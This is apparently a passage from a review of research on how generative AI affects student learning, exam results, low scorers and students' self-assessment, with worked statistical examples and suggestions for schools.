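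Contractor and Reyes cite studies that give some reason to doubt that people who do worse on exams can learn the missing skills later, on the job. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. An AI drafting tool improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. If AI helps people build on existing skills more than it helps them acquire new ones, unassisted tests matter most for students.

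Unassisted exams can still test the wrong things, such as whether students remember a command that any chatbot would supply. They also don't measure any skill in working with AI that students gain from practice. Researchers could measure that skill by giving every student the same AI in a second exam and comparing their scores with the AI's score alone. The exam would need problems that the AI can't solve by itself.

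The Corvinus final was an accidental, imperfect version of this test. Everyone had AI for the exam, and the group that had used it all term scored about the same as the other group. If using AI all term had taught students to work with it better, that group should have scored higher. But AI could do much of the exam by itself, so students' skill at working with it may have had little effect on their scores.

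## Low scorers and the spread of exam results

An exam taken without AI can show what students know, but the average score doesn't show how many failed. In the average, a 10-point gain for a strong student cancels out a 10-point loss for a student near the pass mark. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, point out that most experiments on generative AI in education report average effects, which don't show who gained and who lost.

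### The same average with more failures

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam with a pass mark of 40 after doing their homework without AI. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 55 and an SD of 10. If they had used AI for their homework, the average would still have been 55, but the SD would have been 13. The share who fail depends on how many SDs the pass mark is below the average:

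Without AI: (55 − 40) ÷ 10 = 1.5 SD, so 6.7 percent fail

With AI: (55 − 40) ÷ 13 = 1.15 SD, so 12.4 percent fail

The number of failures rises from about 67 to 124, but AI has no effect on the average because the number of students scoring above 70 rises by just as much. With an SD of 13, about 95 students would fail even if AI raised the average to 57.

Dang and Nguyen cite a case in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business mentor. The mentor had no effect on average, because weaker performers did worse and stronger ones did better.

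People who ask whether AI harms low scorers may be asking whether students who were already weak lose more than others, whether exam scores spread out, or whether more students fall below a fixed mark. These questions can have different answers, and researchers can answer the first only with scores from before the students had AI. In the invented exam, scores spread out and more students failed, but the extra failures could be students who were always weak or average students who stopped practising.

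### Comparing the bottom of two groups

A quantile effect is the difference between two groups' scores at the same position in the ranking. The 10th percentile is the score that 10 percent of students fall below. In the invented exam, it is 42.2 without AI and 38.3 with AI, so the quantile effect at the 10th percentile is about −4 points. The effect at the median is zero. A threshold effect is the difference between the groups in the share of students above or below a fixed mark. At the pass mark of 40, AI raises the share who fail by almost 6 percentage points.

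Neither measure shows how AI affects individual students. Suppose Ali, Beth and Carl would score 40, 50 and 60 without AI, and 60, 50 and 40 with it. The list of scores is the same either way, so every quantile and threshold effect is zero, even though Carl scores 20 points lower with AI. Researchers couldn't detect this from the exam scores alone, because they see each student's result only with AI or only without it. The effect at the 10th percentile is the effect on the weakest students only if AI leaves the ranking unchanged. That is doubtful when some students have AI do their homework, since a strong student who copies AI's answers can fall behind a weaker one who doesn't.

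#### Threshold effects at Middlebury

Contractor and Reyes calculated how access to AI changed students' chances of reaching each score on two tests. On the immediate test, which had five questions, students with access were 8.3 percentage points more likely to get at least two right (p = 0.071) and 10.6 points more likely to get at least three right (p = 0.094). The effects at higher scores were positive but smaller. On the ten-question test a week later, the largest effect was a 9.8-point increase in the share of students who got at least six right. The researchers conclude that AI raised scores in the middle of the distribution and left the lowest and highest scores largely unchanged.

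The evidence for this is weak. Neither effect on the immediate test is significant at the 5 percent level. The number of questions a student gets right equals the number of thresholds the student passes, so the threshold effects should add up to roughly the effect on the average. The average rose by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.36 of a question out of five, but the effects at two and three right answers add up to only 0.19. Nearly half of the gain must therefore come from the thresholds at one, four and five right answers.

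In the March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes described the gains as concentrated among "middle-performing students", but threshold effects can't show which students gained. A student who would have got one question right without AI and gets four right with it passes the thresholds at two, three and four. This low scorer's gain therefore adds to the effect in the middle of the distribution.

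### Students who started out weak or strong

To find out what happens to students who were already weak, researchers have to group them by earlier marks. Strömberg and colleagues divided students in the Chinese county into thirds by their average exam score in September 2022, when almost nobody there used AI. They had scores that old only for the 8,466 students who were in grades 9 and 12 in 2025. The strongest students lost the most:

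| Effect on scores, as a percentage of the average score without AI | Bottom third | Top third |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly exams, 6 to 10 months after starting | −16% | −24% |
| Entrance exams, two or more years after starting | −11% | −18% |

The difference of 8 percentage points on monthly exams is about 0.5 SD. Timing may explain about 1 of the 8 points. AI users in the top third had started two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third, and the penalty for using AI was larger in earlier years, shrinking by about a third of a point per month.

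The choice of unit matters more, because these percentages are shares of the average score without AI, not of each group's own earlier score. If that average is 100 and scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 14, the bottom third would average about 85 and the top third about 115. A 16-point loss would then be 19 percent of the bottom third's score, and a 24-point loss would be 21 percent of the top third's. Weak and strong students may therefore have lost almost the same share of their own scores.

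#### A narrower spread with more failures

The gap between strong and weak students narrowed because the top third fell further, but this doesn't mean fewer students failed. Suppose AI lowers the average in the invented exam from 55 to 45 and the SD from 10 to 8. The scores are closer together, but the pass mark is now only about 0.6 SD below the average, and about 266 of the 1,000 students fail instead of 67. The main results from the Chinese county don't include the share of students below a pass mark, so they don't show how many more failed.

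The overall spread of scores may not have narrowed, even though the average gap between the top and bottom thirds shrank. Losses were much larger among students who reported more hours of AI use, so two students who started with the same score could end up far apart.

#### Larger benefits for students who were ahead

In several other studies, students who already knew more gained the most from AI. In the trial by Li, Liu and Ye at Chinese universities, the guided chatbot helped students more if they already knew the course material, though the published summaries report no quantile or threshold effects. In the German programming experiments, ChatGPT widened the gap between students with low and high prior knowledge. In the July version of the Middlebury paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that gains tended to be larger for students in the upper quarters of college grades and SAT scores than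 for those in the bottom quarter. But each quarter has only about 53 students, split between those with and without AI, so its margin of error is more than 0.5 SD, which is larger than the average gain.

In the Esperanto experiment, advice on using ChatGPT seemed to help women with high marks most, and Franco and colleagues warn that AI may reinforce existing inequalities. Before the experiment, they predicted that the advice would narrow the gap between students with first-class marks (70 percent or above) and the rest. They also planned to compare how many students scored below 5 or above 10 on the 15-question exam, but the paper's abstract gives no result for either.

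The groups in this comparison are small too. If students were split evenly among the four combinations of gender and higher or lower marks, each combination would have about 48 students with the advice and 48 in the control group, and the margin of error would be about 0.4 SD. The researchers had written in their plan that this analysis was "quite involved" for the number of students they expected.

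These results don't necessarily conflict with those from the Chinese county. Most students who used AI there had it do their homework, and strong students may have lost more because they had been learning more from homework. In the experiments, more students used AI to learn, and those who know more can ask better questions and spot more of its mistakes. Dang and Nguyen call the effort and expertise needed for this checking the "judgement burden", and argue that it is heaviest for weak students, who know the least.

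### AI study materials checked by a tutor

If weak students gain less because they can't check what AI tells them, they should gain more when somebody else checks it. Dang and Nguyen studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK business school in which a tutor checked the AI's answers. The course had 85 students in 2023/24 and another 85 in 2024/25. Students took microeconomics in the first half and macroeconomics in the second. A single two-hour exam at the end, with 50 marks for each half, decided the whole grade.

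In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer uploaded slides, readings and assessment guidance to NotebookLM, a Google tool that generates material from documents the user supplies. For each week's topic, NotebookLM produced a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions with answers, and a study guide with practice questions and model answers. A graduate teaching assistant whom students knew from tutorials checked everything against the course documents and rewrote the prompts or regenerated sections where the output was vague or didn't match the course. Students received the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified" and didn't have to prompt the AI themselves. The microeconomics half of the course had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before.

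| Exam marks out of 50, 2023/24 → 2024/25 | Average | SD | Students below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 → 34.26 | 4.32 → 4.67 | 6 → 16 |
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 → 34.85 | 7.09 → 5.03 | 20 → 9 |

The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the change in average marks in macroeconomics with the change in microeconomics. Marks rose by 0.73 in macroeconomics and fell by 1.61 in microeconomics, the half without AI materials, so the estimated effect is 2.34 marks, or 0.33 SD. More than two thirds of this effect comes from the fall in microeconomics.

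The change at the lower end was much larger. A mark of 30 out of 50 is 60 percent, the boundary for an upper-second-class degree, which most graduate employers look for. The number of students scoring below 30 fell by 11 in macroeconomics and rose by 10 in microeconomics. The difference of 21 students is 24.7 percent of a class of 85 (p = 0.001). The difference was also statistically significant at every other mark from 23 to 31, but at none above.

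The quantile effects show a similar pattern. The effect was 11 marks at the 10th percentile (plausible range 5 to 13), 5 marks at the 20th (−1 to 10), and close to zero from the 30th upwards. About three quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks.

A few very low marks could have produced the average effect, so Dang and Nguyen recalculated it without the eight students who had done worst in macroeconomics in 2023/24. The average effect fell from 2.34 to 1.41 marks and was no longer statistically significant. The threshold effect at 30 marks fell only from 24.7 to 19.9 percentage points and remained significant. The threshold effect is less sensitive to very low marks because students with 15 and 29 marks count equally as below 30, although the student with 15 lowers the average much more.

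The study can't show whether such materials prevent failure. No student failed the course in either year, and so few scored below 20 in either half that the effect at that mark (−2.4 points) could easily be due to chance.

#### Whether the materials caused the change

The materials may have helped weak students most because they covered the definitions and standard models that students need for an upper second. A first-class mark also requires applying the models to unfamiliar cases, which the materials didn't teach. The study can't separate the effect of the tutor's checking from that of having more to study, because no students received unchecked materials. The practice questions alone could have helped, as a form of retrieval practice.

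The materials may not have caused the whole change. Students revised for both halves of the course at the same time, and may have moved some of their effort to macroeconomics because it had new resources. That would raise macroeconomics marks and lower microeconomics marks, which is what happened. Dang and Nguyen argue that such a shift should have weakened the correlation between each student's two marks, which instead rose from 0.28 to 0.48. But that rise could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence against such a shift.

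The most unusual set of marks, macroeconomics in 2023/24, also predates the AI materials. Its standard deviation was 7.1, compared with between 4 and just over 5 for the other three sets. If something other than the lack of AI materials caused an unusual number of low marks that year, they would probably have become rarer the next year anyway. The examiners wrote both years' papers at the same time, which makes a change in difficulty less likely, but the researchers had marks from only one earlier year and couldn't check whether it was typical.

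Even if the materials made low marks rarer, the weakest students may not have gained. The researchers had no earlier scores for these students, and the two years had no students in common. In 2023/24, marks in the macroeconomics half of the course also poorly predicted marks in the microeconomics half, so the students at the bottom in one were often not at the bottom in the other. About 82 percent of the class listened to each podcast, and about 60 percent opened the study guides, but there are no individual records to show whether low scorers were among them.

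A trial that gave some students checked materials and others unchecked versions of the same ones would answer several of these questions. The materials would take little time to prepare, since producing and checking five weeks' worth took about two and a half hours.

### Small samples, missing students and many comparisons

Dang and Nguyen recommend that studies of AI in education report the share of students below important grade boundaries and the change in spread, as well as the average. Universities and schools already have the marks they need, but most experiments are too small to detect even a large change in failures. In the invented exam, the failure rate rose from 6.7 to 12.4 percent. Researchers would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise. With 100 in each group, about as many as at Middlebury, the margin of error would be 8 percentage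 points, which is larger than the rise.

Weak students can also appear to lose less because they have fewer marks to lose, a problem known as a floor effect. In the Turkish trial, the control group's average exam score was only about 1.2 SD above zero. A bell curve with that average would put 12 percent of students below zero, so many real scores must have been close to zero. A student who would have scored 3 without AI can lose at most 3 points, however little they learn. Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier grades changed the effect on the exam, but a floor effect could have hidden larger harm to weak students. An easier exam would be better for detecting such harm.

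In Code in Place, by contrast, most scores were near the maximum. Nie and colleagues report a median of 95.9 out of 100 both for students offered GPT-4 and for those not offered it. A quarter of students scored below 80.8 with the offer and below 79.5 without it. This small apparent gain for low scorers, like the higher average, may only reflect which students didn't take the exam.

Counting everyone in each group avoids this problem. About 33 percent of all students offered GPT-4 took the exam and scored roughly 80 or more, compared with about 36 percent of those not offered it. So the offer seems to have helped low scorers among students who took the exam, but not to have increased the share of all students who took it and did well.

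Rules against cheating can also remove low scorers. In Nottingham, students who left the test page could not finish the exam, and Franco and colleagues planned to leave them out of the results. Struggling students may be more tempted to look up an answer. Losing low scorers is less of a concern at Middlebury, because 205 of the 211 students returned for the second test.

Researchers who compare many groups of students will also find some differences by chance. Nie and colleagues ran 15 statistical tests. If AI had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, there would be a 54 percent chance that at least one result looked significant at the 5 percent level. To correct for this, they multiplied each p-value by 15. The apparent rise in exam participation among students in the poorest countries had a p-value of 0.045 before this correction and 0.68 after it.

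One difference between groups remained statistically significant after the correction. Among students with some but not much programming experience, the offer lowered exam participation by 7.5 points (corrected p = 0.014). Among those with the least experience, it lowered participation by only 2.8 points. The offer may have discouraged beginners less than students who already knew a little, though the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

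## Judging and adjusting AI-assisted learning

Counting the students who score below a pass mark comes too late to help them, so students and teachers need to judge before the exam how much students have learned from work done with AI. Calibration is how closely such a judgement matches the student's result on an unassisted test. Students often misjudge how AI affects their learning, and AI can also make homework marks misleading for teachers.

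### What students think they have learned

At the end of the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had answered correctly on the test a week after the study session, and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. Students who had studied without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while those who had been allowed to use it guessed that it had raised theirs by 3.0 points. The measured effect was 3.9 points.

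More than 80 percent of students at the college already used AI, so the control students were not new to it, but they had not just tried it on this task. Some may also have imagined having AI during the test, which would explain part of their optimism.

The average guess of 3.0 points is close to the truth, but guesses that were much too high could have cancelled out guesses that were much too low. Students in both groups also underestimated their own scores, thinking they had got about 37 or 38 percent of the questions right when the average was 51 percent.

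Students can fail to notice when AI has improved or worsened their results. Straight after the study session, students with access to AI did better on the test than the control group but rated their own knowledge no higher. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, but according to Strömberg and colleagues, they did not think they had done worse or learned less.

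One reason may be that learning often feels unpleasant. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, who found that students at first took the extra mental effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less. A student who struggles through a problem set may therefore feel less successful than one who reads a chatbot's clear solutions.

An experiment in seven English secondary schools found this kind of mistake with AI. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had 405 students aged 14 and 15 study two short history passages, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every student studied one passage with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5. For the other passage, about half took notes without AI, and the rest took notes and also used the chatbot.

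Three days later, the students took an unannounced test. Those who had taken notes on one passage without AI scored 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions about it, compared with 8.8 on the passage they had studied with the chatbot. The difference was 0.44 SD, and notes also led by 0.38 SD on questions that tested deeper understanding. Yet the same students had rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning than taking notes. They had also found it more enjoyable and less effort, and 42 percent preferred it, compared with 27 percent who preferred notes.

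The students gave these ratings straight after studying, and the chatbot may have helped them understand the passage at the time. Kreijkes and colleagues did not test them that day, so they can't tell whether it did. But a student who chose a study method by how helpful it felt would often have chosen the one that led to worse results three days later.

### When better homework goes with worse exams

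Teachers usually rely on homework marks to correct students' mistaken impressions. In the Chinese county, this worked for students who did not use AI, because those with higher homework scores also had higher exam scores. But Strömberg and colleagues found that among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores tended to have lower exam scores.

The AI users with the best homework scores probably relied on AI the most, since they finished their assignments faster. Those who scored 20 percent above the average for students without AI took about 43 minutes per assignment, compared with about 62 minutes for those who matched that average. Relying on AI could both raise their homework marks and lower their exam marks, but the higher homework marks did not themselves make them worse at exams.

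A teacher who doesn't know which students use AI can't tell whether an excellent homework mark comes from one of the strongest students in the class or from one of those who have practised least. If the teacher offers extra help only to students with poor homework marks, some of those who need it most will miss out.

Software that detects AI-written text doesn't solve this problem, because it can at best show who wrote an essay, and a student may have learned a lot while AI wrote part of it. At Middlebury, a detection program flagged 86 percent of the text from students who only had AI write for them, and 21 percent from students who only had it explain things or comment on their work. Students who did both had 57 percent of their text flagged but had the highest average score on the test right afterwards. The groups were small, so the ranking may be due to chance.

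### Trials that tried to change how students use AI

If students can't tell which uses of AI help them, teachers could show them. Several trials have tested this, with mixed results.

#### Emails before an exam

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two experiments in an econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. He built a version of ChatGPT that drew on ten semesters of course materials and made it available to all students. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails encouraging them to use it. The share who used it was 11 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group, where it was 51 percent, but exam scores were only 0.05 SD higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

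Before the final exam, Gallegos held a new lottery. This time, half of the students received three emails with prompts to paste into the chatbot. Students could use one prompt to instruct the chatbot to act as a tutor, ask diagnostic questions and guide them step by step without giving the final answer. They could use another to request five exam-style questions without solutions, then answer them and have their answers corrected. With the last, they could have the chatbot solve a problem and then look for mistakes in its own answer.

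Students who were sent these emails scored 0.22 SD higher on the final exam. Their pass rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the control group's 65 percent. Some control students also saw the advice, mostly because they received the emails anyway or heard about them from classmates. After a correction for this, the estimated gain was 0.39 SD for students who saw the advice because of the lottery.

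Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The results suggest this, since both sets of emails raised use of the chatbot by about the same amount. But the difference between the two effects is 0.17 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.3 SD, so it could be due to chance. The final exam also decided whether students could move on to the next stage of their degree, which gave them more reason to follow advice.

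The emails may also have helped students who never opened the chatbot. The emails came from the course coordinators and named specific topics for exam practice, including the Gauss–Markov assumptions and the Probit and Logit models, which students could have taken as a hint about what to revise. Emails that listed the same topics without mentioning AI would have made a better comparison.

#### Five set prompts

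The largest gain came from a smaller experiment, *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). It introduced students at Michigan Technological University to construction, which they had not studied before. The students then reviewed the material with slides alone, with an AI system they could use freely, or with the same system and five set prompts. The prompts were for a short explanation of each topic, its key points, a real-world example, a concept that students often confuse with it, and the most important misconception about it.

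On a test taken immediately afterwards, the average score was 15.4 out of 27 with slides, 15.7 with free use of AI and 18.9 with the set prompts. Compared with slides, free use of AI raised scores by 0.09 standard deviations and the set prompts by 0.86.

The benefit of the prompts is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The analysis covers only 95 students, so the 0.86 SD benefit has a margin of error of about 0.5 SD. The researchers excluded 24 of the original 119 students, half of them from the slide group, because their responses were incomplete. They did not test the students again later.

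The prompts are a surprising way to make students think, because the AI picks out the key points and comes up with the example while the student reads. They may have worked mainly by making sure students covered each topic properly, including the distinctions and misconceptions they would not have thought to ask about.

Students clearly improved on questions they answered in their own words, but their gain on multiple-choice questions was not statistically significant. Gallegos found the same pattern among business students in his course, who took an exam with both kinds of question. A teacher who uses a multiple-choice quiz to test a new way of using AI could therefore miss a real improvement.

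#### Taking notes as well

In the English experiment, Kreijkes and colleagues found that students remembered more when they took notes while using the chatbot than when they used the chatbot alone. The gains were 0.13 SD on factual questions and 0.14 SD on understanding, and both barely reached statistical significance. When students had to write down everything they could remember, note-taking made no difference.

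Taking notes without the chatbot seems to have worked even better. On factual questions, the advantage over using the chatbot alone was 1.35 marks out of 20 larger for notes alone than for notes with the chatbot. This result is less certain because different students used the two methods and the researchers had not designed the experiment to compare them directly. But it suggests that adding a good study habit to AI use may give students only part of the benefit they would have gained from the habit alone.

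#### Lessons on writing better prompts

Students can also learn to write better prompts without learning more of their subject. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four short lessons, all of which encouraged them to use AI as a tutor. The researchers then scored the students' prompts on criteria such as whether students described what they found difficult and told the AI not to give the solution.

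| Lesson | Typical time | Prompt score before | Prompt score six weeks later | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 1 minute | 24% | 31% | 67.2% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 minutes | 24% | 39% | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 24% | 40% | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing prompts, with feedback | 37 minutes | 23% | 47% | 71.0% |

Students who took the longest lesson improved their prompts the most, but final exam scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Students whose confidence in using AI grew more also did no better in the exam, so confidence with AI does not show that a student is ready for a test without it.

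The lessons may still have affected learning despite these results. Students who had the longest lesson scored 3.8 points higher in the exam than those who read the reminder. That is about 0.23 SD, almost the same as the effect of Gallegos's emails, but the margin of error here is about 4.5 points. Every student received at least the reminder, so the trial can't show how any of the lessons compares with no lesson at all. Only 431 of the 1,024 students in the lottery completed every stage.

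In the Esperanto experiment, advice on using ChatGPT did not raise exam scores, which is stronger evidence against relying on advice. But that advice was more general than the ready-made prompts used in Chile. Exact prompts may work better because students don't have to turn a principle into a question while learning the subject. No trial has compared the two kinds of advice in the same course.

### Checking what students have learned

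A teacher can find out whether a particular class is learning without knowing which prompts work best. Five proposed steps would help, though these trials did not test the full procedure.

| Step | What has been tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A short check without AI soon after the assisted work | Recalling material improves later memory | Using such checks to make up for practice lost to AI |
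| Another check a week or more later | Researchers use delayed tests to measure what students retain | Making them a routine part of AI-assisted homework |
| A record of the help AI gave | Researchers have studied chat logs | Asking students to hand in a log with their homework |
| A comparison of predicted and actual scores | Researchers have measured students' errors | Showing students their errors so that they change how they work |
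| A separate look at the lowest scorers | Researchers have compared students below fixed marks | Using the results to decide who gets help |

Chat logs are a more reliable record of how students used AI than the students' own reports. According to the logs at Middlebury, 29 percent of the students with access had AI draft text for them, but only 17 percent said so when Contractor and Reyes asked a week later. Students might report even less if they thought their answers could affect their grades.

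#### An invented class of five

Suppose five students have ten quadratic equations for homework and may use AI. When they hand in their work, each predicts how many of ten similar problems they could solve without AI a week later. The teacher gives them ten problems to solve without AI in the next lesson and ten more the following week.

| Student (invented) | Help from AI | Homework | Prediction | Next lesson | A week later |
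|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hints | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ben | None | 7 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Chloe | Full answers | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | Explanations | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Ella | Full answers | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 9.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Chloe and Ella have perfect homework but the lowest scores on the check a week later. If the pass mark is 5, only Ella fails the check in the next lesson, because Chloe still remembers just enough to pass. The teacher needs the check a week later to see that both have a problem.

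The predictions are 1.8 points too high on average, but this understates how badly the students judge themselves because Ben's underestimate of 2 points cancels out Dev's overestimate of 2 points. If we ignore whether each prediction is too high or too low, the average error is 2.6 points, and Chloe's error is 5.

To see whether weak students are especially overconfident, the teacher should identify them by an earlier score, such as the check in the next lesson. Choosing the students who score lowest a week later would exaggerate their overconfidence, because some of them would have had a bad day. Ella and Chloe scored lowest on the earlier check, and they overestimate by 4.5 points on average. The other three students' errors cancel out, although only Ana's prediction is correct.

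These scores don't prove that AI caused the problem. Chloe and Ella may have asked for full answers because they were already lost. The teacher could look at their marks from before they used AI, or have them do the next assignment with hints only and see whether their later scores improve. A single check of ten problems is also a rough measure, because a student who can solve 60 percent of such problems will usually score between 3 and 9. The teacher should wait for a pattern over several assignments before drawing conclusions about one student.

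### What schools could change

Schools can also change what they reward, how they supervise homework, which tools they provide and what they tell students.

#### More assessment without AI

Closed-book tests are the most reliable way to find out what students can do alone. They might also discourage students from having AI do their homework. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students who value knowledge more are less likely to delegate, and a test that counts towards the grade gives students more reason to value knowledge.

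Evidence from the Chinese county gives strong reason to doubt that exams are enough to keep students from outsourcing their homework to AI. Students there took closed-book exams every month, and the college entrance exam alone decides university admission, yet most AI users still seem to have outsourced their homework. Their marks fell slowly, so they may not have connected the decline with AI.

A short check after each assignment would make the connection between homework scores and exam scores easier to see. It might also make up for some of the retrieval practice students skipped. The main drawback is the time it takes, perhaps ten minutes of lessons a week plus marking.

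#### Monitoring homework time

A school that already sets homework online can check for suspiciously short completion times with little extra work. The 50-minute cut-off suited the Chinese county, but another school would have to work out its own from the times of students it knows worked without AI.

Students could easily fake longer times if fast ones were punished, so teachers should treat a fast time only as a reason to check what the student can do without AI. Making students spend longer may not help them learn. In the English experiment, time spent on a passage did not predict later scores, though all students had to spend between 10 and 15 minutes on it.

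Supervised homework sessions would be harder to get around. They would also cost much more, since somebody has to be in the room.

#### Tools that withhold answers

In the Turkish trial, students whose chatbot withheld answers avoided the exam loss but did not gain. Replacing ordinary chatbots with such a tool may therefore prevent harm, but introducing it where students now work without AI may not raise scores.

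Preparing material for each problem, as teachers in Turkey did, also takes time. The case for these tools is strongest in supervised lessons, where students can't easily switch to an ordinary chatbot.

#### Information for students

Telling students how to use AI takes less effort than any other response. Gallegos sent three emails, and the shortest lesson in Toronto took about a minute. Even a small gain would justify that effort, but the evidence for a gain is mixed.

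A general warning that copying is bad for learning may tell students little they don't already know. When Contractor and Reyes asked Middlebury students an open question about how AI affects learning in college, 55 percent of those whose answers could be analysed said that it depended on how people used it, and 43 percent mentioned that AI lets students skip the work. These students may be better informed than most, but students elsewhere can also know that copying is harmful and still do it late at night with an assignment due.

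Ready-made prompts at least make the better choice easier. Students might be persuaded more by their own results than by a warning, because a student who predicted a score of 8 but got 3 has a specific reason to change. This needs testing, because students could also blame the test or give up.

Information also can't remove students' reasons for delegating. Contractor and Reyes suggest that when high grades are easy to get, students may try to stand out through activities outside their courses and have AI do their coursework to free up time. These students may be outsourcing deliberately, and understanding better how little they learn from it would change their behaviour only if they needed the course material later.

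Instructors of a large course could test these responses on their own students, as Gallegos did with about 300. For example, they could randomly assign students to receive ready-made prompts, a short weekly check or both, then compare the groups' average marks and failure rates on the same closed-book exam.
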